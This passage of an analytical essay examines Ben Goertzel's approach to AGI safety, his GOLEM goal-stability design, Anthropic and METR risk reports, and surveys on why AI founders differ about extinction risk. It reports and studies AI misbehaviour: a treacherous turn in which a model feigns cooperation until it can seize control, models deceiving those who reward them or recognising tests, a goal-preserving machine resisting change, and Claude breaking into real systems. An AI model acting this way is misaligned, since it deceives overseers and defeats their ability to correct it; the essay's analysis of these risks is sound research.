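The fourth step has its own problem, because Goertzel did not believe humanity could choose to pause. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Joel Pitt imagined an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AGI is close. Some countries might then ban AGI, but others would carry on for the benefits, and secret AGI research would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. An earlier ban would fail too, they argued, because nobody could write a rule that separated AGI research from useful software. If they were right, the experiments could show that AGI was very dangerous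 and people still couldn't stop. That would leave only the Nanny, itself an AGI that someone would have to make safe.

### The case against proof

Goertzel and Pitt thought that proving an AGI safe would require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. That may be the least lasting obstacle, since mathematics advances. Goertzel's other reasons for doubting that such a proof is possible are harder to answer.

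One problem is that a proof covers an idealised computer. Applying it to a real one requires assumptions about the physics of the hardware, which physicists may have to revise. Even well-understood physics can violate a proof's assumptions. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory. A proof that treated the rows as independent would have missed this. Goertzel added that no proof can rule out aliens who are waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat us. He is right, but the same is true of every plan, including his, and a proof that ruled out only the machine's own errors would still be worth having.

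Another problem is that nobody can say precisely what "safe" or "friendly" means. Goertzel and Pitt imagine a man called Bob Jones, who often wants to kill all Martians but would like to be a nonviolent person. Yudkowsky had proposed giving an AGI the goal of doing what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. An AGI with that goal would ignore Bob's urge because he aspires to something better. Goertzel had proposed a compact, consistent set of values close to those humanity has now. An AGI with those values would ignore the urge because few people share it. If many people wanted to kill Martians, the two definitions might give different answers, and a mathematician could prove a machine safe by one but not the other.

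Goertzel also suspected that any mind that is both highly intelligent and efficient has to be somewhat unpredictable. People can work out in advance what a program with unlimited time will choose, because it can check every option in a fixed order, but a program with limited time has to take shortcuts, and which ones it takes depends on what it has learned. He based this on neuroscience and his own design work, but had no proof.

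He may be right, but a machine can be unpredictable in detail and still stay within known limits. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but its programmers can be certain that it will never move a rook diagonally, because a short piece of code checks every move. A similar check for harm would need a definition of harm as exact as the rules of chess. The difficulty of defining safety is therefore Goertzel's strongest reason, and it would hold even if the other two were wrong.

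### GOLEM

Goertzel did design an AGI that might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence, a property he calls steadfastness. In *GOLEM* (2014), he gave what he called an informal but careful argument that the design could do this. GOLEM is a framework built around another AGI, such as OpenCog, which supplies the first versions of several parts. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) lists GOLEM's eight components and describes a "fixed" version in which some of them can never change.

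| Component | What it does | Can it change in the fixed version? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Program | Controls the machine's current behaviour | Yes |
| Goal Evaluator | Scores possible futures by how well they meet the goal | No |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
| Historical Repository | Stores past actions, internal states and observations | Contents only |
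| Memory Manager | Decides what to store and delete | Yes |
| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have done in the past | No |
| Metaprogram | Uses the Searcher to find and install better parts | No |

Suppose the Searcher finds a candidate program *P*. For each possible future *W*, the Predictor estimates the probability *p*(*W* | *P*) that running *P* will lead to it, and the Goal Evaluator gives that future a score *u*(*W*). The candidate's overall score is the sum, over all the futures, of

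*p*(*W* | *P*) × *u*(*W*).

The Metaprogram installs the candidate with the highest total. Suppose one candidate would make the machine a little cleverer and lead to a future that scores 0.8. Another would make it much cleverer, but with an even chance that it abandons the goal. The future scores 0.95 if the machine keeps the goal and 0.1 if it doesn't, so this candidate's total is 0.525. GOLEM installs the first candidate because it scores every change by its current goal.

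The coffee robot switched off its microphone for the same reason. GOLEM keeps its original goal, so if the designers get that goal slightly wrong, it will preserve their mistake. Goertzel also describes an "adaptive" GOLEM, in which experience can change everything, including the goal. He finds this version more attractive ethically, since it seems peculiar to him for people to bind a far more intelligent being forever, but he accepts that the fixed version would be easier to prove safe.

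The Tester also has a weakness, because it approves a Predictor that would have done well in the past, while a machine that is rapidly becoming more intelligent will face situations unlike any in its records. If the Predictor is wrong about those situations, GOLEM could install a program that abandons the goal because the Predictor forecast that the program would pursue it.

Goertzel called GOLEM impractical because it would waste so much computing power. A program as short as a 38-character line of text has about 300 bits, and there are 2³⁰⁰ possible programs of that length, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A good Searcher would skip nearly all of them, but it would already need to be very intelligent. GOLEM would still have to predict and score the possible futures for each remaining program. Goertzel told Muehlhauser in 2012 that he didn't know whether anyone would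 ever be able to build GOLEM.

He has kept working on the problem. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) draws on theorems about operations that settle down when repeated. The basic idea is simple. If a machine's first rewrite changes its goals by an amount *d*, and each later change is at most a fraction *k* of the one before, with *k* less than 1, its goals never move further from the original than

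*d* ÷ (1 − *k*).

With *k* at 0.9, the total change is at most ten times the first change. If the changes do not shrink, the goals can drift without limit. Somebody would still have to find a way to measure the distance between two sets of goals and show that a real machine meets the condition.

### Teaching values

Goertzel didn't expect a proof, so he put his hopes in upbringing. He and Pitt matched different kinds of memory to different kinds of ethical knowledge. An AGI would use its memories of past events to judge similar situations, its general knowledge to reason about right and wrong, and its practised skills to behave well out of habit. Something like human empathy would make it sensitive to people's feelings. They thought a mature mind needs all of these, so a list of rules from programmers would not be enough.

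They planned to start with OpenCog characters in a video game, with human players as teachers. A character would begin with a bias towards seeking its teacher's approval. The teacher would reward or scold it, explain why, and follow the same principles in front of it. The lessons would suit its stage of development, so it would learn to share before anyone discussed the nature of justice with it. In his 2021 paper, Goertzel describes four stages: pre-ethical, conventional, mature and reflective. At the reflective stage, a mind is open to changing even its deepest principles. He thinks that few people come close to this stage and that AGIs may eventually go far beyond us.

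A machine that can revise its deepest principles can also revise the ones its teachers gave it. Goertzel would probably welcome this if the machine had become wiser, but the teachers might not be able to tell whether it had. The bias towards approval has a more immediate problem, which Byrnes raised with his remote control example. A character that cares about approval may learn to deceive the person who gives it.

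Goertzel and Pitt knew they couldn't rely on the comparison with children. They noted that human empathy has its roots in touch and in breathing in time with other people, which a program in a video game never experiences. They also had little experimental evidence. In 2012 they were giving their characters goals that included maintaining energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, and they admitted they had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness.

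GoodAI's method was a graded curriculum. In a 2016 paper, Rosa and Feyereisl described a "School for AI" in which staff would design a series of tasks, train a program on them in a simulated visual world, and use its results to improve both the program and the tasks. They applied this only to skills, though GoodAI later hoped to teach values the same way. A graded curriculum helps with safety because teachers can check each stage before starting the next.

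Values are harder to grade than skills. A program that hasn't learned chess will lose games, but a program that is honest only when someone might check could get the same marks at every stage as one that is always honest.

### Good behaviour in a weak machine

People who wanted a safe design first have a general objection to learning from early systems: a machine may behave well while it is weak and differently once it is strong, even without any deceit. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky discussed a machine that has learned to value human smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems friendly. If it became much stronger, it might pursue the same goal by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

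A machine could also pretend to be cooperative until it was strong enough to take control, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. Suppose that cooperating with people is worth 10 to a machine, taking control is worth 100, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. The machine will cooperate as long as its chance of success is below 10 per cent. If researchers test it only when its chance is below that, it will behave like a machine that would never try to take control.

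More tests of the same kind do not help. If a machine passes 10,000 independent tests, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such situations. They learn nothing from this about a situation in which the machine could win, unless they tested one.

A hard takeoff would make the objection much stronger. A reader of the 2012 dialogue argued that an AI would become enormously powerful very quickly, and that its goals would become fixed once it understood its own workings well enough to rewrite itself. Its teachers might be able to correct it before then, but any error that remained afterwards would be permanent.

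Goertzel's answer was his 2010 prediction that progress up to human level would be gradual. If he was right, researchers can safely study AI toddlers and butlers. This is a good defence of the first three steps, but it doesn't show that lessons from a toddler will hold for a superintelligence, and Goertzel himself expected rapid progress after human level. Researchers would therefore learn least about the danger from the systems that are safest to study.

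He and Pitt suggested two ways to gain time. The first was to give AGIs a strong built-in wish to consult people and other AGIs before changing themselves, which would help as long as the wish survived the changes. The second was to start AGI research early, while computers were slow, so that ethical theory could keep up. Otherwise, they warned, people who cared less about ethics could rush ahead by brute force once they had better hardware. They admitted that a community of well-behaved AGIs could not protect anyone from a single member that had a hard takeoff.

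### What experiments on language models have found

Goertzel's own systems have not been capable enough to test his plan, and in 2023, thirteen years after his post, he still had no theory for the third step. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, published that year, he and his colleagues wrote that how goals evolve in a self-modifying system of this kind is "not at all well understood at the moment". Goertzel's intuition was that such a system would tend towards compassion.

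AI companies have meanwhile done something close to the first two steps with language models. They build a model, study its behaviour, and use what they learn on the next one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies heavily on this kind of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of current ones. The company now rates the danger slightly higher than it did. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible", and the 2026 report called it low.

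Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

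This is roughly what Goertzel's opponents would have predicted. If a model is safe because it is weak, its record gives little reason to trust a stronger one. Anthropic's report acknowledges this problem, listing among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. It also lists that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Researchers can also miss behaviour that is already in their records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. The search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August 2026 while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth case, from January.

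Even so, Anthropic found these cases by studying what its models had done. A proof that Claude was safe inside a simulation would not have prevented them, because a configuration error had connected the simulation to the real internet. Studying real systems produces the kind of knowledge Goertzel wanted, but it hasn't produced a theory that reliably predicts how the next, stronger system will behave.

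Goertzel could also reply that language models are the wrong systems to study. OpenCog stores part of its knowledge as explicit concepts and logical relations. He and Pitt thought this would make it easier for one AGI to inspect another, and it might also make inspection easier for people. But OpenCog also stores knowledge in patterns more like a neural network's, and Goertzel and Pitt expected it to learn concepts that can't be translated compactly into shared language. Nobody knows whether a much more capable version would be easier to check than Claude.

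### The speed of progress so far

Goertzel's plan can work only if researchers have enough time between the first useful systems and the first dangerous ones. If that gap is *T* months, and building a system, studying it and applying the lessons takes *c* months, they have about *T* ÷ *c* chances to learn. With a six-year gap and a six-month cycle, they have twelve. If progress is twice as fast but each cycle still takes six months, they have six, and if takeoff happens within days, they have none.

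According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic estimated in a public report in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the same report, the company put the figure just below two and allowed that it might be higher.

METR then sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. AI could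 not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers saw "signs of life".

METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models in the analysis. It is unsure how closely the scores track wider abilities. Even a doubling of speed over about a year is far slower than the hard takeoff Bostrom had in mind, which would take days or hours. Goertzel's prediction of a gradual approach has therefore held up so far, at least at this one company.

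Gradual progress can still be too fast for the people checking it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report, which covered models up to 15 July, came out on 20 October and 5 November. If Anthropic was progressing at twice the old rate, it would have made about seven months' worth of progress in the meantime. METR had already judged in May that the company's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

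Not everyone who would have to take part in Goertzel's fourth step can see the evidence, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this information could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable in a race, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for the conclusion. Goertzel imagined humanity deciding based on shared scientific knowledge, but so far a few companies hold much of that knowledge.

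### Results that would favour each side

Researchers could test Goertzel's approach by predicting how each new model will behave before they train it. They would measure how often weaker models deceive, cheat or resist correction, then publish predicted rates for a stronger one. If the predictions kept coming true as models gained more ability and more freedom to act, researchers would have much of the theory that Goertzel's third step requires. His opponents would have a much stronger case if a series of models passed every test and the next one then misbehaved in a way nobody had predicted.

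A second test would be to train models to hide a bad goal and ask a separate team to find it. If the team kept succeeding as the models improved, people could put more trust in experiments. If it succeeded less often, good results from ordinary tests would be weaker evidence of safety with each generation.

For takeoff, the next few doublings in research speed matter more than the one METR reported. Goertzel's plan would benefit if progress stayed steady, or if each doubling took at least as long as the last. If the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them would in theory fit within two years, and researchers would soon run out of time to study anything.

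None of these results could show that a provably safe AGI is possible. Those who want a safe design first would also have to prove something useful about a machine that people can afford to build, and neither they nor Goertzel has done so.

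## Did theories of intelligence shape views of risk?

The founders defended their views of the risk with ideas from their own research. Hawkins drew on his theory that the brain understands the world by building maps of it, Goertzel on his idea of AI minds that grow up among people, and Schmidhuber on his work on artificial curiosity. Two hypotheses could explain this. The concern hypothesis is that a founder's theory of intelligence determines how worried he is. The premise hypothesis is that his theory determines only which part of the extinction argument he attacks, and something else determines whether he is worried.

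If the concern hypothesis is true, founders with the same theory should be about equally worried, and those who change their theory should often change their minds about the danger. If the premise hypothesis is true, founders with the same theory may differ in how worried they are, but those who reject the argument should reject the same premise. Both hypotheses could be false, for example if the founders took their objections from friends or from their reading.

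### The founders compared

The levels of concern in this table are rough judgements from what the founders have said in public.

| Founder | Theory of intelligence | What he disputes | Concern about extinction | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Hawkins | A learned model of the world | Instrumental convergence, fast takeoff | Very low | Argued against the fear; called for treaties on misuse |
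| Ben Goertzel | Many algorithms sharing one store of knowledge | Fragile values, and the step from "possible" to "likely" | Accepts the possibility but gives no number | Wrote rebuttals; designed GOLEM; proposed an AGI Nanny |
| Marek Rosa | Skills that make a search more efficient | No premise in detail | Moderate in 2017, low by 2023 | Funded workshops and a prize on the AI race |
| Scott Phoenix | Human concepts learned from human-like experience | The urgency | Low | Signed the 2015 open letter |
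| Dileep George | Brain-inspired models with common sense | Badly specified goals, fast takeoff | Low | Signed the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Learning driven by curiosity | That machines would want what we need | Low, though he thinks nobody can guarantee friendliness | Signed the 2017 letter on weapons |
| Gary Marcus | Learning from less data than neural networks need | That AI could easily kill everyone | Low for extinction, high for lesser disasters | Signed the pause letter; testified to the US Senate |

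The premise hypothesis fits several founders well. Hawkins thinks intelligence is a model and a model has no goals, so he disputes the premise about goals. George counts common sense as part of intelligence, so he doubts that an intelligent machine would dry up the oceans. Marcus has long thought deep learning is unreliable, and he worries most about unreliable AI being widely used.

Rosa's case shows that a theory of intelligence can be only loosely connected to views of risk. He thinks each skill should help a machine learn the next. That is equally consistent with AGI arriving gradually, because skills come one at a time, and with progress accelerating, because each skill makes the next one easier. The participants in GoodAI's 2017 workshop expected exponential growth.

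Hawkins kept the same view of the risk after he changed his theory of intelligence. Numenta released the Thousand Brains Theory in 2018, but his 2021 book reached the same conclusion about AI as his 2014 talk. This suggests that the details of his theory made little difference. His main idea, that the neocortex has no goals of its own, may still have shaped his view, because he continued to believe it. Rosa became less cautious between 2018 and 2023, while GoodAI was moving from its own designs to language models. But ChatGPT appeared and he started looking for investors in the same period, so it is hard to know which of these changed his mind.

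### Similar theories, different conclusions

The disagreement between Hawkins and Byrnes is good evidence against the concern hypothesis. They share most of a theory of the brain, but only Byrnes thinks that a machine based on that theory could wipe out humanity. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes writes that Hawkins and George would probably accept most or all of his view that the neocortex learns from scratch.

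They also agree that a machine's drives have to come from outside its learned model. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games by earning rewards. If its programmers set every reward to zero, MuZero would produce random outputs forever.

The disagreement is about what people will build, a question of business and engineering that a theory of the neocortex can't settle. Byrnes expects companies to want machines with preferences about the state of the world weeks or months ahead, because a machine without them will get little done, and a less careful competitor will overtake its makers. Those preferences lead to instrumental convergence, because the machine has time to benefit from gaining resources.

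Randall O'Reilly, who leads the brain-modelling project Leabra, also believes that the neocortex learns from scratch. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) classed Leabra as active on safety because of a 2017 paper with ideas for making brain-like AGI safer. So at least one other group that models the brain has taken safety more seriously than Hawkins does.

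A defender of the concern hypothesis could reply that Byrnes and Hawkins hold slightly different theories. Byrnes thinks that solving hard problems depends on reward, while Hawkins thinks a bare model can be intelligent, and this difference might explain why only Byrnes is worried. The comparison also has a selection effect. Byrnes is in it because he wrote a long review disagreeing with Hawkins, and readers who agreed with the whole book had less reason to write one.

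George worked with Hawkins at Numenta, and both are calm, as the concern hypothesis predicts, but for different reasons. Hawkins relies mainly on the absence of goals, and George relies on common sense and gradual progress. That difference counts only slightly against the premise hypothesis, because George had left Numenta eight years before the Thousand Brains Theory came out. Their shared calm is also only weak evidence for the concern hypothesis, because most of the founders are calm. Even if only five of the seven founders in the table counted as calm, both people would be calm in 10 of the 21 possible pairs.

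Goertzel makes a different comparison with Shane Legg, who worked for him at Webmind and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In between, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measured it by adding up, for every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate,

2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*),

where *V*(*μ*) is the total reward the machine can expect to earn there, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 5 bits has a weight of 1/32, so simple environments matter most. The formula doesn't restrict what earns a reward.

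Legg defines intelligence in terms of achieving goals and Hawkins does not, but this difference alone doesn't explain why Legg is more worried. Goertzel is less worried than Legg, yet he has defined AGI in much the same way, as "the ability to achieve a variety of goals" in many different environments. Schmidhuber is also less worried, though his curious machines maximise a reward and Legg took his doctorate at Schmidhuber's institute in Switzerland.

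In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that nobody had a good estimate. Goertzel had no estimate either. Legg also doubted that people could make AGI safe before they knew how it would work, and Goertzel made a similar case for experiments.

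Both men thought the probability of disaster was unknown. Goertzel concluded that nobody had shown a disaster to be likely, and worried more about misuse, while Legg put AI at the top of his list of risks. They differed over how cautious to be when the probability is unknown, and neither man's theory of intelligence settles that. Theory could still have had some effect, because Legg had spent the years after Webmind on a more mathematical approach than Goertzel's, which may have made the danger seem more real to him.

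### Other explanations

People with very different theories of intelligence have been as sure of their designs as Hawkins was of his. OpenCog predicts on its website that an AGI should behave more ethically than any human being, and adds that detailed design work has "done nothing to degrade this belief". According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, the company Susaro promises that it will be "virtually impossible" for its systems to become unfriendly. The founder of another company, Monad, thinks nobody needs to worry about safety if they build AGI properly.

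This suggests that having a design makes people confident, whatever the design is. This explanation is better supported than its rivals, but part of the pattern must come from selection, because people who think their own design might kill everyone are likely to stop working on it. One reader of Byrnes's review, who had studied neuroscience, gave up trying to work out the brain's learning algorithm when he realised that knowing it before people had prepared could be dangerous.

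Commercial interest gives founders another reason to be calm. Goertzel's CV (2021) lists several business posts, including five years as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, and a public panic about AGI would have been bad for most of those businesses. But Legg, who was worried about AI risk, had a company to protect too. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

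In 2020, purely corporate projects were only slightly more likely than purely academic ones to engage with safety, at least by a looser measure that includes projects that only acknowledge the issue. The figures were 19 of 42 corporate projects (45 per cent) and 5 of 13 academic ones (38 per cent). Companies also have more reason than professors to advertise their concern. Rosa fits the commercial explanation best, since GoodAI did its work on the AI race while he was funding the company himself, and he dismissed calls to slow down when he was looking for outside money.

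Vicarious's investors may have had wishes about the company's stance on AI risk, but it would have been hard to please them all. CB Insights lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Good Ventures among them, and Musk and Zuckerberg argued publicly in 2017 about whether AI was dangerous. There is no sign that any investor asked Phoenix or George to take a particular position.

The expected time to AGI explains Phoenix's view fairly well, since he thought the research was at too early a stage for safety work, but it does not explain much else. Goertzel expects AGI by about 2029 and is optimistic, but Legg, who in 2011 gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, was worried. Byrnes is also worried, and he expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he allows that it could come earlier or later. Rosa became less willing to slow down after he decided that AGI was close.

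Transhumanists who expect superhuman machines to transform their lives have a reason to want them soon, but also a reason to fear getting them wrong. In his 2010 post on the IEET site, Goertzel wrote that he would like to become a "transhuman superbeing", and that people who preferred to remain ordinary humans should be able to. His opponents had similar hopes. Michael Vassar, who led the Singularity Institute, sat on the board of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, which Goertzel chaired.

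Ties to the Singularity Institute did not make founders agree with it. Goertzel had the closest ties and wrote the longest rebuttals. He also said that the economist Robin Hanson and Ray Kurzweil knew the institute's views well and rejected the Scary Idea. Such ties may still have made founders more likely to work on the problem. Duettmann and colleagues list GoodAI's Olga Afanasjeva alongside Rob Bensinger of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and GoodAI did more about the AI race than the other companies. But GoodAI may have sought these people out because it was already concerned.

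### Choosing a theory because it seems safe

Views of risk can also influence which theory someone chooses. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a nonprofit in Tokyo, wants to build AGI by copying the structure of the whole brain, partly for safety. It calls this approach "a relatively safe choice" because the first AGI would be similar to us. The American company New Sapience says it has thought deeply about safety and chosen a "fully deterministic" method that is safer than the alternatives. McCaleb has expressed a similar hope about Astera's brain-inspired research.

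The founders of the older companies probably did not choose their theories this way. Hawkins said in the Fridman interview that he realised in the early 1980s how much the brain relies on prediction, long before anyone had worked out the modern extinction argument. Goertzel was already building Webmind when Yudkowsky came to ask its staff to stop. Rosa says he has wanted to create AGI since he was 15.

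Worries about safety may still have partly shaped their later work. Goertzel would have had little reason to design GOLEM if nobody had asked whether a self-improving machine would keep its goals. He and Pitt also developed their ideas about teaching ethics to an AGI as an alternative both to holding back AGI research and to what they called "plunging recklessly into the complete unknown".

### What conference surveys found

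The survey closest to these founders took place at AGI-09, a 2009 conference in the series that Goertzel started. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 attendees for *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and all but four of the 21 were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median forecasts for an AI that could pass the Turing test by holding a conversation as well as a person: a 10 per cent chance by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075.

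The survey also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first such AI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that opinions "diverged wildly". Four respondents put the probability above 60 per cent regardless of who built the AI. Some respondents worried more about the AI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

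Most of the respondents preferred an integrative approach to AGI, as Goertzel does, but they disagreed widely about the danger. This is mild evidence against the concern hypothesis. It would be stronger if the results showed which approach the four most pessimistic respondents preferred. There were also only 21 respondents, so even if they had been a random sample of AGI researchers, the share of all AGI researchers who were that pessimistic could have been anywhere from about 8 to 40 per cent.

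The writer James Barrat and Goertzel sent two questions to people who had attended the 2011 conference. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 people answered, out of more than 200 registrations, and that about 85 per cent of those who answered thought AGI would be good for humanity overall. They could answer only "true" or "false". Someone who saw a 20 per cent chance of extinction and an 80 per cent chance of a wonderful future could reasonably have chosen "true", so the result is weak evidence of how many of them feared extinction.

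### What surveys of AGI projects found

Baum's 2017 survey covered projects instead of people. He found 45 projects working on AGI, and in 2020 he and two colleagues repeated the survey with a wider search and found 72. Using only public information, they classed a project as active if it had dedicated efforts on AGI safety, moderate if it only acknowledged the issue, dismissive if it argued that the concerns were wrong, and unspecified if they could not tell. The 2017 figures here come from their later recoding.

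| Engagement with safety | 2017 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 38 |
| Total | 45 | 72 |

The share of active projects fell from 29 to 25 per cent, but this doesn't show that interest declined. Most of the newly found projects were small companies, and many already existed in 2017. When Fitzgerald and colleagues added the projects that the first survey had missed, they counted 16 active projects out of 70 in 2017, or 23 per cent.

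The survey includes nearly all of the founders' companies, but it is not a good guide to what the founders believed.

| Project | Position on safety | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Numenta | Dismissive | Hawkins said that machine intelligence posed no threat to humanity |
| OpenCog | Active | Its website predicts that AGI will behave ethically |
| SingularityNET | Unspecified | None |
| GoodAI | Active | It had a safety team, led by Marek Havrda |
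| Vicarious | Active | Its website promised "high standards of industrial safety" |
| NNAISENSE | Moderate | Its co-founder Bas Steunebrink proposed a safety project in 2016 |
| Uber AI Labs, formerly Geometric Intelligence | Unspecified | None |
| DeepMind | Active | It did safety research with OpenAI |

Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, but only OpenCog is classed as active on safety. Its prediction that AGI will be good is a strange reason for that label. Vicarious received the same label as DeepMind for promising to deal with safety issues as it developed its products, which any maker of industrial robots might promise. The evidence for NNAISENSE concerns Steunebrink, not Schmidhuber.

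The coding rules also hide some disagreement. A project that works on safety counts as active even if the people behind it dismiss the extinction argument. Susaro, for example, counts as active, although its founder has called a whole class of doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent". Goertzel, Rosa and Afanasjeva commented on drafts of the 2020 report, which may have made it more accurate but also gave them a chance to influence how it described their own projects.

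### What AI experts disagree about

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts about their beliefs. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

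Field found that people's beliefs about AI tended to fall into two groups. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool and thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Other people saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and they wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Overall, 37 per cent agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals, and 51 per cent agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

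This is the best survey evidence for the concern hypothesis, because people's ideas about what AI is correlated with how worried they were. Hawkins fits almost perfectly into the first group, which sees AI as a tool. Goertzel and Schmidhuber don't fit either group, because they expect AGIs to be independent agents that people can't fully control, but they are still fairly calm. The belief that AI is a tool is also much vaguer than a theory of intelligence, since two people could share it while disagreeing about how the brain works or how to build AGI.

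Knowledge of the safety literature also seemed to matter. Only 21 per cent of the experts knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those more familiar with the term tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Among those who knew the term well, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But only about two dozen people knew it well, so the gap would have disappeared if three of them had answered differently.

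Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in his study came from a fellowship on AI safety. He had each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions changed very little. Ignorance of the arguments can't explain Goertzel's scepticism, because he had been arguing with the people behind them since 2000.

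Field's participants are mostly machine learning academics, so they are less like the founders than the people at Goertzel's conferences are. About 90 per cent of the people he emailed didn't reply, and those who did may have had stronger opinions than the rest. A proper test of the two hypotheses would require asking people to describe their theory of intelligence and then say which premises of the extinction argument they reject, and none of these surveys did this.

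There are too few founders to establish why some are more worried than others. Suppose someone tests nine explanations, each a yes-or-no trait assigned to each of the seven founders by a coin toss. Any one trait has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the pattern of worry with at most one exception. The chance that at least one of the nine does so is about 44 per cent, even though none of them has any effect.
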